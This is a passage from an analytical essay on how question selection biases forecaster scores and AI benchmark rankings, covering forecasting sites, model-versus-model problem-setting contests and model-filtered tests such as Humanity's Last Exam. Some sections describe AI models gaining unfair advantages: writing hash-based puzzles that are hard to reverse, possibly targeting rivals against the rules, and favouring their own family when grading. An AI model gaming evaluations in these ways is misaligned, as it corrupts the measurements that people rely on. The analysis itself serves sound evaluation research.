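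This makes it harder to base rewards on the finding by Merkle and colleagues. The number of questions a forecaster answers may be a good sign of skill when nobody is rewarded for it, but if it counted towards a ranking, weak forecasters could raise it by copying.

Forecasters can also manipulate the comparison group. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens many fake accounts and uses them to submit bad forecasts, which makes the crowd look worse and the forecaster's real account look better. The tactic works best on questions that few other people answer, and a forecaster who can choose the questions can pick those.

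### Filling in the missing forecasts

Another approach is to give forecasters a score for every question, including those they skipped. The results depend heavily on the score given to skipped questions, much as an exam result depends on whether a blank answer counts as wrong.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, scores forecasters relative to the median. According to Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, the site takes a forecaster's Brier score for each day and subtracts the median score of everyone with a forecast that day. It then averages the differences over all the days the question was open, counting days without a forecast as zero. Skipping a question therefore gives the same result as matching the median score every day, so forecasters have a reason to answer only when they expect to do better than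 the median.

The rule also lets people choose when to answer. In Schuler and colleagues' example, which uses the doubled scale, a question stays open for two days and the event then happens. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 75% on both days gets −0.5, and someone who says 75% only on the second day gets −0.25, which is a reasonable reward for being right early. But someone who says 25% on both days gets +0.5, while someone who says 25% only on the second day gets +0.25. The late forecaster gets a better score than the early one despite making the same mistake with more information.

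Schuler and colleagues propose a score that gives the worst possible result for any day without a forecast and puts more weight on errors close to the outcome. This removes the reason to wait or skip questions, but it makes the score depend largely on how much time people have. Ignoring the weighting by date, suppose a skilled forecaster averages 0.10 on 60 questions and has no time for the other 40. With a score of 1 for each missing answer, the overall average is 0.46. Someone who knows nothing and enters 50% for all 100 questions gets a better score of 0.25.

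Filling in gaps this way can work when forecasters' jobs require them to answer every question, but with volunteers the results would reflect free time as well as ability.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Item response models, which are related to the Rasch model, use only the forecasts people made, so they don't need to fill in missing scores. Because a forecast is a probability instead of a right or wrong answer, these models first convert Brier scores to a scale on which the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

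Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that such a model can account for how well each question separates good forecasters from bad ones, as well as for its difficulty. Nearly everyone does well on an event that is almost certain, so a good score on it is weak evidence of skill. The model would therefore give Anna less credit for the 95% questions than her raw score does. A simpler alternative is the standardised Brier score, which subtracts the average score on a question from the forecaster's score and divides the result by the spread of scores on that question.

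Tests of these models have been encouraging. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues applied one to a geopolitical forecasting tournament in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*. *An IRT forecasting model* used three years of data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in an IARPA tournament, to estimate each forecaster's skill. These estimates predicted Brier scores in the fourth year better than the forecasters' earlier Brier scores or the model of Merkle and colleagues did.

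As Bradlow and Thomas found with examinations, the weakness is that people may choose the questions they will do well on. If Ben answers only questions about Polish politics, because he lived in Warsaw for years, and beats everyone on them, the model will rate him as highly skilled. It has no data showing that he would do badly on oil prices.

### Who writes the questions

A sponsor can avoid most of these problems by writing the questions itself and giving everyone the same ones. IARPA did this in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, which compared whole research teams. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each team built its own platform and held its own tournament, but all the teams used the same questions. The questions covered several subjects and looked from a few weeks to several months ahead. Because the questions were shared, no team could improve its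 position by choosing more predictable events.

Within a team, individual volunteers still differed in how many questions they answered. This mattered because the Good Judgment Project promoted its best performers to elite groups of "superforecasters". Atanasov and Himmelstein say the project ranked people at the end of each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. They advise organisers with enough resources to take the top 2%.

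Giving all forecasters the same questions removes the selection effect, but luck still has a large effect on the rankings. In Aldous's simulations, a forecaster whose typical error is 5 percentage points smaller than a rival's has about a 75% chance of beating that rival over 100 questions. But with 300 contestants whose typical errors range from 0 to 30 points, the winner is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker contestants make errors that happen to move their forecasts toward the actual outcomes. Aldous warns that the model treats people's errors as independent, when real forecasters often read the same news and make the same mistakes.

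On Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, unlike in IARPA's tournaments, users may propose questions and also forecast on them. Someone who does both has more influence over their score than someone who only skips questions, because they can pick a subject they have already researched and set the threshold. For example, if a country has recorded 1,900 measles cases by September, it is close to certain to record at least 2,000 that year, and an early forecast of 99% on that question will probably earn an excellent Brier score. Under relative scoring, the question's author would do better to choose a threshold that other people are likely to misjudge, perhaps because they don't know how the health agency counts cases.

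Forecasters who write a question may also have an advantage if its wording is ambiguous, because they know which reading they had in mind and other forecasters have to guess. Even careful questions fairly often turn out to be unclear or impossible to settle. Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

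The experiments on menus of questions don't show how much authors gain in practice from writing their own questions, because nobody in them wrote one. A platform that records who proposed each question could begin to estimate this by comparing authors' relative scores on their own questions with their relative scores on other people's questions about similar subjects. Part of the difference would still come from authors knowing more about the subjects they write about. Checking how the same people do on questions that another expert wrote in the same field would help account for that.

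Choosing the questions does not always help a forecaster. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought raw materials would become cheaper, offered to bet against anyone who expected them to become scarce. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted, and Simon let them choose the materials. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total inflation-adjusted price had risen after ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

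Ehrlich was wrong about all five metals, but the five predictions were not fully independent tests. The metals' prices depend on many of the same things, including how fast global manufacturing grows, so one wrong view of the 1980s could make all five predictions fail.

The result also depended heavily on the decade. Economists later re-ran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The investor Jeremy Grantham pointed out in 2011 that if the bet had continued until then, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals, and also on a broader basket of commodities. The result is therefore weak evidence about which of them was the better forecaster, but it does show that someone can choose the questions freely, pick ones that look favourable and still lose.

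Related questions create a similar problem in tests of AI forecasters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine asking a model in 2023 a set of questions about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A model that assumes the same winner throughout will score either extremely well or terribly, with about even odds. A model that truthfully reports a 50% chance for each side will almost never come first. Whoever chooses the questions decides how many depend on the same event, and therefore how much this kind of gamble can raise a model's score.

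### AI forecasters and machine-written questions

Developers want to test AI forecasters on thousands of questions without waiting years for the answers. A quick way to do this is to have a language model turn recent news articles into questions, then ask another model to answer them as if the events were still in the future. The person or model writing the questions already knows what happened, and the questions can reflect that knowledge.

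News reports mostly describe things that happened and rarely mention things that didn't, so questions based on them may reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, which look for simple patterns in the text, could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one set derived from news articles. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think of asking that unless it had happened or they were making up a false variation on something that had. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they accept that this is a subjective judgment.

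Developers of these question sets have tried to fix this by adding similar questions with the opposite answer. This removes the simplest shortcut, answering yes to every question, but the questions are still oddly specific.

Choosing old questions that people wrote before the event can also leak answers. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 might include the question because its answer is already known. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

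Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch avoided leaks of this kind by having AI agents write questions about future events. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, the agents used news articles and company forecasts to write 14,073 questions that would have answers by the end of the year. Other agents checked whether each question was interesting, clear and possible to settle. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

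The question writer had instructions to choose events with a chance of between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%, and to set the threshold in any numerical question where the answer was most uncertain. A self-interested writer would want roughly the opposite. Human experts who rated 149 of the questions accepted about 75%, thought 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

In January 2026 the researchers compared the models' forecasts with the outcomes. Each model forecast every question, so differences in the questions' irreducible randomness did not affect the comparison.

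| Model making the forecasts | Model doing the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

About 29% of the events happened. Someone who answered 29% to every question would have scored about 0.207, and all five models did better.

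Bosse and colleagues don't say which model wrote the questions, but it was probably one of those they scored. They list eight models used in the experiments, of which only GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were publicly available when the agents wrote the questions. The table includes scores for all four. This inference assumes that the list is complete and that the model that wrote the questions was public.

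The model that wrote the questions showed no obvious advantage from doing so. Gemini 3 Pro came first, and it had not been publicly released when the agents wrote the questions. The other models finished roughly in the order expected from their general ability. A model that writes questions about events it is unsure of could even make the test harder for itself than for a model with different gaps in its knowledge. To measure the effect, the researchers would need to test the same models on questions from a different author.

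Gemini 3 Pro also judged the outcomes. Three agents running on it decided whether each event had happened, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 resolved their disagreements. If Gemini 3 Pro tends to misread the news in the same way when forecasting and judging, its wrong forecasts could count as correct.

A human expert checked 100 of the outcomes and found that two had the wrong yes-or-no answer and two more belonged to questions that the agents should have cancelled. At that rate, wrong outcomes are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.015 between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. To do so, Gemini would need to have given the wrong answer about 38 percentage points more probability than GPT-5 did, on average, across the questions with a wrong outcome. But the sample is small, and the true error rate could be several times higher.

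The question writer also had habits that a forecaster could learn. Many questions asked whether a large institution would follow through on an announcement within three months. The answer was almost always no, because governments and international bodies are slow. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened, so the models hadn't fully learned this pattern. A developer who trained a model on questions from the same writer could improve its score partly by teaching it these habits.

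Real events happen only once, so nobody can observe their true chances. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) instead ask models about simulated worlds, such as a city-building game and a strategy game. They pause each simulation, describe its state to the model, and then run it forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city has a flood in 30 of the 1,000 runs, the true chance of a flood is about 3%. They can then subtract p(1 − p) from the score to measure only the forecaster's error, which would be zero for both Anna and Ben.

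Even then, the choice of questions still matters. In the strategy game, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events on average. Nine still did better than a simple forecast based on how often similar events occurred in other runs of the game. These nine gave the lowest probabilities in general, which made them worse on events with a chance of between 5% and 95%. A developer who could limit the test to rare events would make such a model look better than it is.

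## Contests in which rivals set each other's problems

In some contests, each contestant writes problems that only the rivals have to solve, unlike on forecasting sites, where people can usually answer the questions they write. Italian mathematicians competed in such contests in the sixteenth century for money, pupils and university posts, and researchers have recently adapted the rules to compare AI models.

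### Tartaglia and Fior

In early 1535 Antonio Maria Fior, a Venetian arithmetician, challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in the same city. Each man wrote thirty problems for the other. *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, History News Network's excerpt from a book by Fabio Toscano, says that they left their lists with a notary on 22 February and had forty or fifty days to solve the problems. Whoever solved more would win, and each man would owe a tavern dinner for every problem he failed to solve.

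The two men had agreed that each list would contain thirty different kinds of problem, but Fior's had only one. According to Katscher, in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*, all thirty came down to an equation of this type, where p and q are known positive numbers:

x³ + px = q

Fior's problems differed only in their stories. In one, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. If the profit is x, he paid x³, so x³ + x = 500 and the profit is about 7.9 ducats. In another, a tree 12 braccia tall breaks so that the height left standing is the cube root of the length that fell, which gives x³ + x = 12.

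A well-known textbook said that no general rule could solve such equations. But Scipione dal Ferro, a lecturer in Bologna, had found one and taught it to Fior:

x = ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) + q/2) − ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) − q/2)

Tartaglia didn't know this rule when he accepted the challenge, and at that point he would probably have failed all thirty problems. He discovered it on 12 February and later solved Fior's whole list in about two hours. His own list mixed algebra and geometry, so no single rule could have helped Fior much. Toscano says that Fior solved none of it, while *Niccolò Tartaglia*, a biography on the mathematics history site MacTutor, says only that Fior made little headway.

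Fior's thirty problems were all essentially the same question, so a single mistake could defeat him, as it could Paul Ehrlich in his bet on five metals. Fior's mistake was thinking that Tartaglia would never find the rule for solving them.

Fior may also have given his rival time to prepare. Katscher puts Tartaglia's discovery of the rule eight days before the solutions were due. In Tartaglia's own account, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, he found it eight days before the sealed problems were collected, and Fior's list is dated 22 February. If that is right, Tartaglia had the rule before he saw the list. He had reason to look for it because Fior had been boasting that he could solve cubic equations. However, much of this story comes from Tartaglia, who had an interest in making his victory look impressive.

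Custom also required contestants to know how to solve the problems they set. In 1548 Tartaglia faced Lodovico Ferrari in Milan, with sixty-two problems on each side, and left after the first day. He complained afterwards that Ferrari had set a problem without knowing a general rule for solving it, which he called "a very shameful thing".

### How MathDuels works

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, turned this kind of contest into a test for 19 AI models. It has four stages:

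1. Each model writes 30 problems across six areas of mathematics. It first writes its own instructions for making a hard problem, then follows them to produce a problem and an answer, and finally tries to make the problem harder.
2. Every model except the author attempts each problem, and a program compares its answer with the author's.
3. If any solver disagrees with the author, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 acts as verifier. It reads the problem and the competing answers, then either rejects the problem as faulty or decides which answer is right. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems.
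4. A Rasch model uses the 10,062 attempts at the other 559 problems to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty. A model's solver rating is its ability, its author rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of the two.

On this scale, a solver rated 400 points above a problem's difficulty has ten-to-one odds of solving it. Authors sometimes get their own problems wrong, and such a problem can't earn its author more credit than the average problem the author answered correctly. This prevents models from gaining by writing hard problems they don't understand.

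| Model | Solver rating | Author rating | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low effort) | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems, which other models solved 62.9% of the time. The order of the top two is uncertain because their 95% intervals mostly overlap.

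Xu and colleagues describe solving problems and writing them as partly separate skills. Among the 19 models, Grok 4.20 ranked seventh at solving and last at writing, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranked last at solving and eighth at writing. The rank correlation between the two skills, calculated from the published ratings, is about 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

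The models struggled to write hard problems. Of the valid problems, 39% were solved by every model, so they didn't help distinguish the models. But the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, wrote harder problems. Of theirs, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three models that had previously been the best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that the test will get harder as stronger models join.

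The direction of that result is believable, but the exact figures are less certain. The 27.6% comes from 275 problems by the two newcomers, although 30 each would make only 60, so the comparison seems to include problems from outside the main run. The other 17 authors include the three earlier leaders, who don't attempt their own problems. Only two leaders could therefore fail each problem that a leader wrote, which slightly lowers the 8.0%.

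### What authors have to prove

Three similar contests ask authors for different evidence that their problems are sound.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) reports 918 duels between pairs drawn from 18 models. Each puzzle is a short computer program that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The model that wrote the puzzle must supply a working input or lose the round.

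In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models take turns writing a mathematics or programming question with a reference answer. The other seven answer it, and then each of the eight models marks every answer except its own.

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models write ten text-based games each, with a hint for each game. The goal was a game that good players lose without the hint and win with it. Each model could revise each of its games once after seeing how the other models played it.

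| Contest | What the author supplies | How the organisers check it | Does the author's score include its own problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDuels | An answer | GPT-5.4 reviews it if any solver disagrees | No |
| The Token Games | A working input | A computer runs the program | No |
| League of LLMs | A reference answer | At least three people check it | No |
| Environment Duels | A useful hint | Models play with and without it | Yes |

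The Token Games has the strictest check, which puzzle setters failed in 28.2% of rounds because their own solutions were wrong. Opponents solved the puzzle in another 55.6%, so setters won about one round in six.

A working input proves that a puzzle has a solution, but not that the author could have found it. An author can start with a secret number and build a puzzle around it using a hash function, which scrambles an input and is hard to reverse. GPT-5.4, the strongest author, used hashing in 48% of its puzzles. Henniger and Poesia gave GPT-5.4 its own valid puzzles again without its notes, and it solved 82.8% of them. It couldn't solve the rest, about one in six, even though it had an answer when it wrote them.

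League of LLMs relies more on judgment. Human checkers found no unsolvable or inconsistent questions, and the rankings stayed largely the same when the markers couldn't see the reference answers. As in MathDuels, models that were good at solving questions weren't always good at writing them. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, was the second-best programmer but wrote some of the easiest programming questions.

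In Environment Duels, models won 78.5% of the revised games without the hint and 91.9% with it. The hardest games and most useful hints came mainly from smaller models. Jin and colleagues suggest that training explains this, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest games and its developers report training it heavily on tasks that AI agents had built.

### How authors can still gain an advantage

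Leaving contestants' own problems out of their scores removes their most direct advantage. The Token Games shows how large that advantage could be. Models solved 90.0% of their own valid puzzles without their notes, while opponents solved 77.4% of the same puzzles. Part of the gap arises because stronger models write more of the valid puzzles.

Excluding contestants' own problems from their scores matters most when there are few contestants. Suppose a model solves 80% of its rivals' problems and all of its own. Counting its own problems would raise its score to 90% with two contestants, but only to about 81% with 19. Environment Duels counts models' own games, which make up a ninth of the total for each model. A model that won all of its own games instead of the average 78.5% would gain about 2.4 percentage points.

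When models are not tested on their own problems, the model that writes the hardest problems gets an easier test than its rivals. In MathDuels, that model is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Rasch model can correct for this as long as the problems are hard for every model.

It can't correct for problems that exploit one rival's weakness, as those on Fior's list were meant to. MathDuels limits the damage by having many authors, who write their problems before seeing anyone's attempts. Each model faces about 530 problems, so failing all 30 from one author would lower its score by less than 6 percentage points.

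Authors in The Token Games have more opportunity to target a rival, because they see how their opponent did in earlier rounds. Henniger and Poesia gave the puzzles from all the duels to three models, one of which had also competed. Ranking authors by how often their puzzles defeated these three models gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often they had defeated their opponents, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that the strongest authors write puzzles that are hard in general. But the comparison averages over each author's 17 opponents, so a tactic that worked against only one of them might not show up.

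In Environment Duels, authors see anonymous records of their rivals' games before revising their own. Their instructions forbid rules aimed at particular opponents, but a model might not comply.

Related models may also find each other's problems easier. OpenAI had five of the 19 entries in MathDuels, including GPT-5.4 at both high and low effort. The contest treats these as separate contestants, so GPT-5.4 at high effort answered problems that the same model had written at low effort. Henniger and Poesia tested for such an advantage in their own contest and found almost none. After adjusting for the strength of both models, a solver was about half a percentage point more likely to solve a puzzle written by a model from its own company, a difference well within what chance could produce. This result may not hold for mathematics problems.

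A model's maker is also an imperfect guide to which other models it resembles. Jin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, which come from three different companies, designed unusually similar games, though they did not play in unusually similar ways.

Models could also favour their own family when they mark each other's answers. In the programming part of League of LLMs, OpenAI's models scored answers from their own family 9 points higher out of 100 than other answers, while DeepSeek's models showed a gap of only 0.85 points. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's answers may have been better. Their published averages support this, because markers from other companies also scored OpenAI's answers about 7 points above the rest. That leaves only about 2 points that could be favouritism.

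GPT-5.4, the verifier in MathDuels, has a clearer conflict of interest because it was also a contestant. To test whether this mattered, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the checks on 414 problems. The two models made the same decision to keep or reject a problem in 97.5% of cases, and when both kept it, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They chose different answers to two problems, and each model was wrong on one of them.

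The agreement on answers is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 didn't favour itself much. The agreement on rejections is weaker evidence than it looks, because faulty problems were so rare that a verifier that never rejected anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about 97% or 98% of the time. Gemini was also a contestant, so a verifier from outside the contest would have made a better comparison.

Basing half of the overall rating on authorship had a more visible effect. Xu and colleagues chose equal weights because they consider writing problems as important as solving them. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 54 points as a solver but trails by 151 as an author, so Gemini comes first only if authorship counts for more than about 26% of the rating.

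Skill at writing problems also decided first place in The Token Games. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 solved problems almost equally well, but GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds as author, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 finished about 300 rating points ahead, even though GPT-5.5 does better on four of the five established benchmarks that Henniger and Poesia used for comparison.

Author ratings also depend on how the organisers ask for problems. When the four strongest authors in MathDuels wrote problems in a single step, solvers got 5.1% of them wrong. With the full three-step procedure, the error rate was 25.0%. A model that responds well to those steps could therefore earn a higher rating than one that is equally good at mathematics but responds less well to them. For someone choosing a model to solve problems, the solver rating is more useful than the overall one. Environment Duels reports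 solving and authoring scores separately, so it doesn't have to decide how to weight them.

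## Benchmarks that keep the questions a model failed

In contests such as MathDuels, a model does well by writing problems that its rivals can't solve. Many benchmark builders also want problems that models can't solve, but they take them from people or older tests and use existing models only to screen them. In a model-filtered benchmark, the builders keep or remove problems based on whether certain AI models answered them correctly, and they usually keep the ones the models got wrong.

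Benchmark builders keep the questions that models failed because older tests have become too easy. By early 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, so its scores barely distinguished them. Filtering makes a test hard again, but the models used for screening often appear in the results too, where they are scored on questions they have already failed.

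### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 public questions on subjects ranging from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI, organised it. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that nearly 1,000 people contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, but many independent researchers also took part. A few contributors listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, not enough to shape the exam much.

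The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several models. Questions with images went to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

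The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers and a group of trained reviewers chose the final set.

Contributors could change a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as a different number of answer options. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a question gets through by luck. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 67% chance of failing it at least once in five attempts.

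The finished exam was very hard for every model that Phan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Did it screen the questions? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text-only questions) | No | 13.4% |

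The screening models answered the questions again for these results and scored above zero mainly because a model's answers vary from run to run. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Grok 2 wasn't used to screen the questions, but it scored about the same as three models of its generation that were. This suggests that most of the questions were hard for all models of that period, not only those used for screening. The comparison doesn't show how much screening lowered the scores, because the table has no results for the questions that models got right during screening.

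### Answering the same questions again

The effect can be large. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 questions in a pool and a 10% chance for each of the other 500, so it scores 50% on average. The builders run it once and keep only the questions it fails. On average, they keep 50 questions from the first group and 450 from the second.

When the model answers these 500 questions again, it gets 45 of the 50 right and 45 of the 450, for a score of 18%. A second model that also scores 50% on the pool, but has unrelated strengths, scores about 50% on the kept questions.

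The covariance identity from the first section gives the same result. On the second run, 9% of the questions in the pool are both kept and answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected if the two were unrelated. The covariance is therefore −0.16. Dividing it by the share of questions kept gives −0.32, which lowers the score from 50% to 18%.

The filter can also hide real progress. Suppose the first model's developer releases a successor that answers correctly 95% of the time on the first half of the pool and 30% of the time on the second.

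| Model | Score on the pool | Score on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| First model, on the run that did the screening | 50% | 0% |
| First model, answering again | 50% | 18% |
| Its successor | 62.5% | 36.5% |
| Unrelated model | 50% | 50% |

The successor does clearly better than the unrelated model on the pool but much worse on the filtered test. The first model's ability hasn't changed, but its rise from 0% to 18% looks like progress.

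More careful screening widens the gap. If the builders run the first model twice and keep only the questions it fails both times, they keep fewer questions that it failed by bad luck, and it scores 11% on a third run. The unrelated model still scores 50%.

Grok 2's score on HLE suggests that real models overlap much more than the two in this example, so the gap between a screening model and one that wasn't used for screening should usually be far smaller than 32 points.

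### Faulty questions and later scores on HLE

Questions with a wrong answer key usually get through this kind of filter, and they can make up a much larger share of the filtered test than of the original pool. Suppose 20 questions in a pool of 1,000 have a wrong key, and the screening model answers 80% of the others correctly. The filter keeps all 20 faulty questions and 196 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 2% to about 9%.

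HLE's reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers therefore offered rewards for finding errors after the release, and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also ran two expert audits of 200 questions each, and removed or revised the kinds of questions that caused trouble in the first audit. They estimate that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions.

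Reviewers disputed about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, had earlier estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

A disputed answer can still be correct. Some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily check, and in several cases a reviewer knew of an old paper that resolved the dispute. But if all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score only about 85%. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on a method for scientific reasoning, lists an average of more than 90% for human experts on HLE, which is hard to reconcile with the audit.

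Scores have risen a lot since the release. *ReThinker* reports about 25.4% for xAI's Grok-4. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports 46.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 without tools. Newer models have probably passed that.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis now treats the original exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on that version.

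Much of the rise from about 3% to 47% must be real, since the questions are difficult and the newer models are far more capable. But the first scores were near zero partly because the filter removed questions that the models of 2024 could answer. Fewer than one in five screening attempts produced a question the models failed, so they could already answer many of the questions that experts tried on them. On an unfiltered set they would have started higher, and the same progress would have looked less sudden.

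### Filtering by a panel of models

Two other benchmarks used a panel of models to filter an existing collection. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, removed questions that more than four of eight models had answered correctly, reviewed the rest and added questions from other sources. BigCodeBench-Hard selected from the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench using several criteria, including that fewer than half of a panel of models could solve the task.

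| Benchmark | Models that voted | Rule for keeping an item | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4, or 6 for text-only questions | All fail, or at most one succeeds if it is multiple-choice | 2,500 public questions |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 | No more than half succeed | 6,580 of 14,042 original MMLU questions |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | A panel | Fewer than half succeed | 148 of 1,140 tasks |

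HLE removed an exact-answer question if any screening model answered it correctly, so every screening model had failed all the exact-answer questions that remained. A majority rule disadvantages each model on the panel less, because some of the questions that model solved can stay. But it also lets a group of similar models outvote the rest. Half of MMLU-Pro's panel came from one model line, Meta's Llama 2.

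### The first systematic test

Phang and colleagues appear to have been the first to test systematically whether the choice of screening model affects the results. They filtered four sets of questions with each of 18 language models in turn. Two sets asked whether one sentence follows from another, and two were multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Their filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on random samples of the questions, using the numbers with which the screening model represents each question rather than the model's answers. It removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until there are few left to remove.

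Filtering with a stronger model generally left harder questions. On one of the sentence sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. Guessing would score about 33%. However, some of the weakest models scored slightly higher when a stronger model did the filtering.

Phang and colleagues then compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by a model with the same pretrained base. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all dropped several places. No model rose, although those in the middle could have.

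The rankings also varied with the choice of screening model when no competitor shared its base. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the questions may have become so hard that most models were close to guessing, so a few lucky answers could change the order. The disputed labels mentioned in the first section were also more common when stronger models did the filtering, which would make the rankings even less reliable.

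The evidence is more limited for a similar pattern in questions that people write to defeat a model. RoBERTa-Large, the targeted model, scored well below chance on two rounds of one such set. A model that just found the questions difficult should have scored about chance, so these questions seem to have been selected for RoBERTa-Large's particular mistakes. But the comparison covered only two targeted models.

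### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

Phang and colleagues tested one screening model at a time, and Li extended the analysis to panels. The first section's result, that a model's own vote can never raise its score, holds as long as the same answers are used for both voting and scoring.

Replacing one panel member with an outside model, while keeping the others, makes no difference for most questions, because the other members' votes already decide whether the question stays. It matters only when the others are evenly split and the outside model disagrees with the member it replaced.

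Some questions stay only if the original member votes. It must have failed these, because a correct answer would have removed them. Others stay only if the outsider votes, and the original member must have solved these. Replacing the original member's vote with the outsider's therefore removes questions the original member got wrong and adds questions it got right, so its score can rise or stay the same but can't fall.

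In symbols, the member's gain from giving up its vote is:

gain = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n

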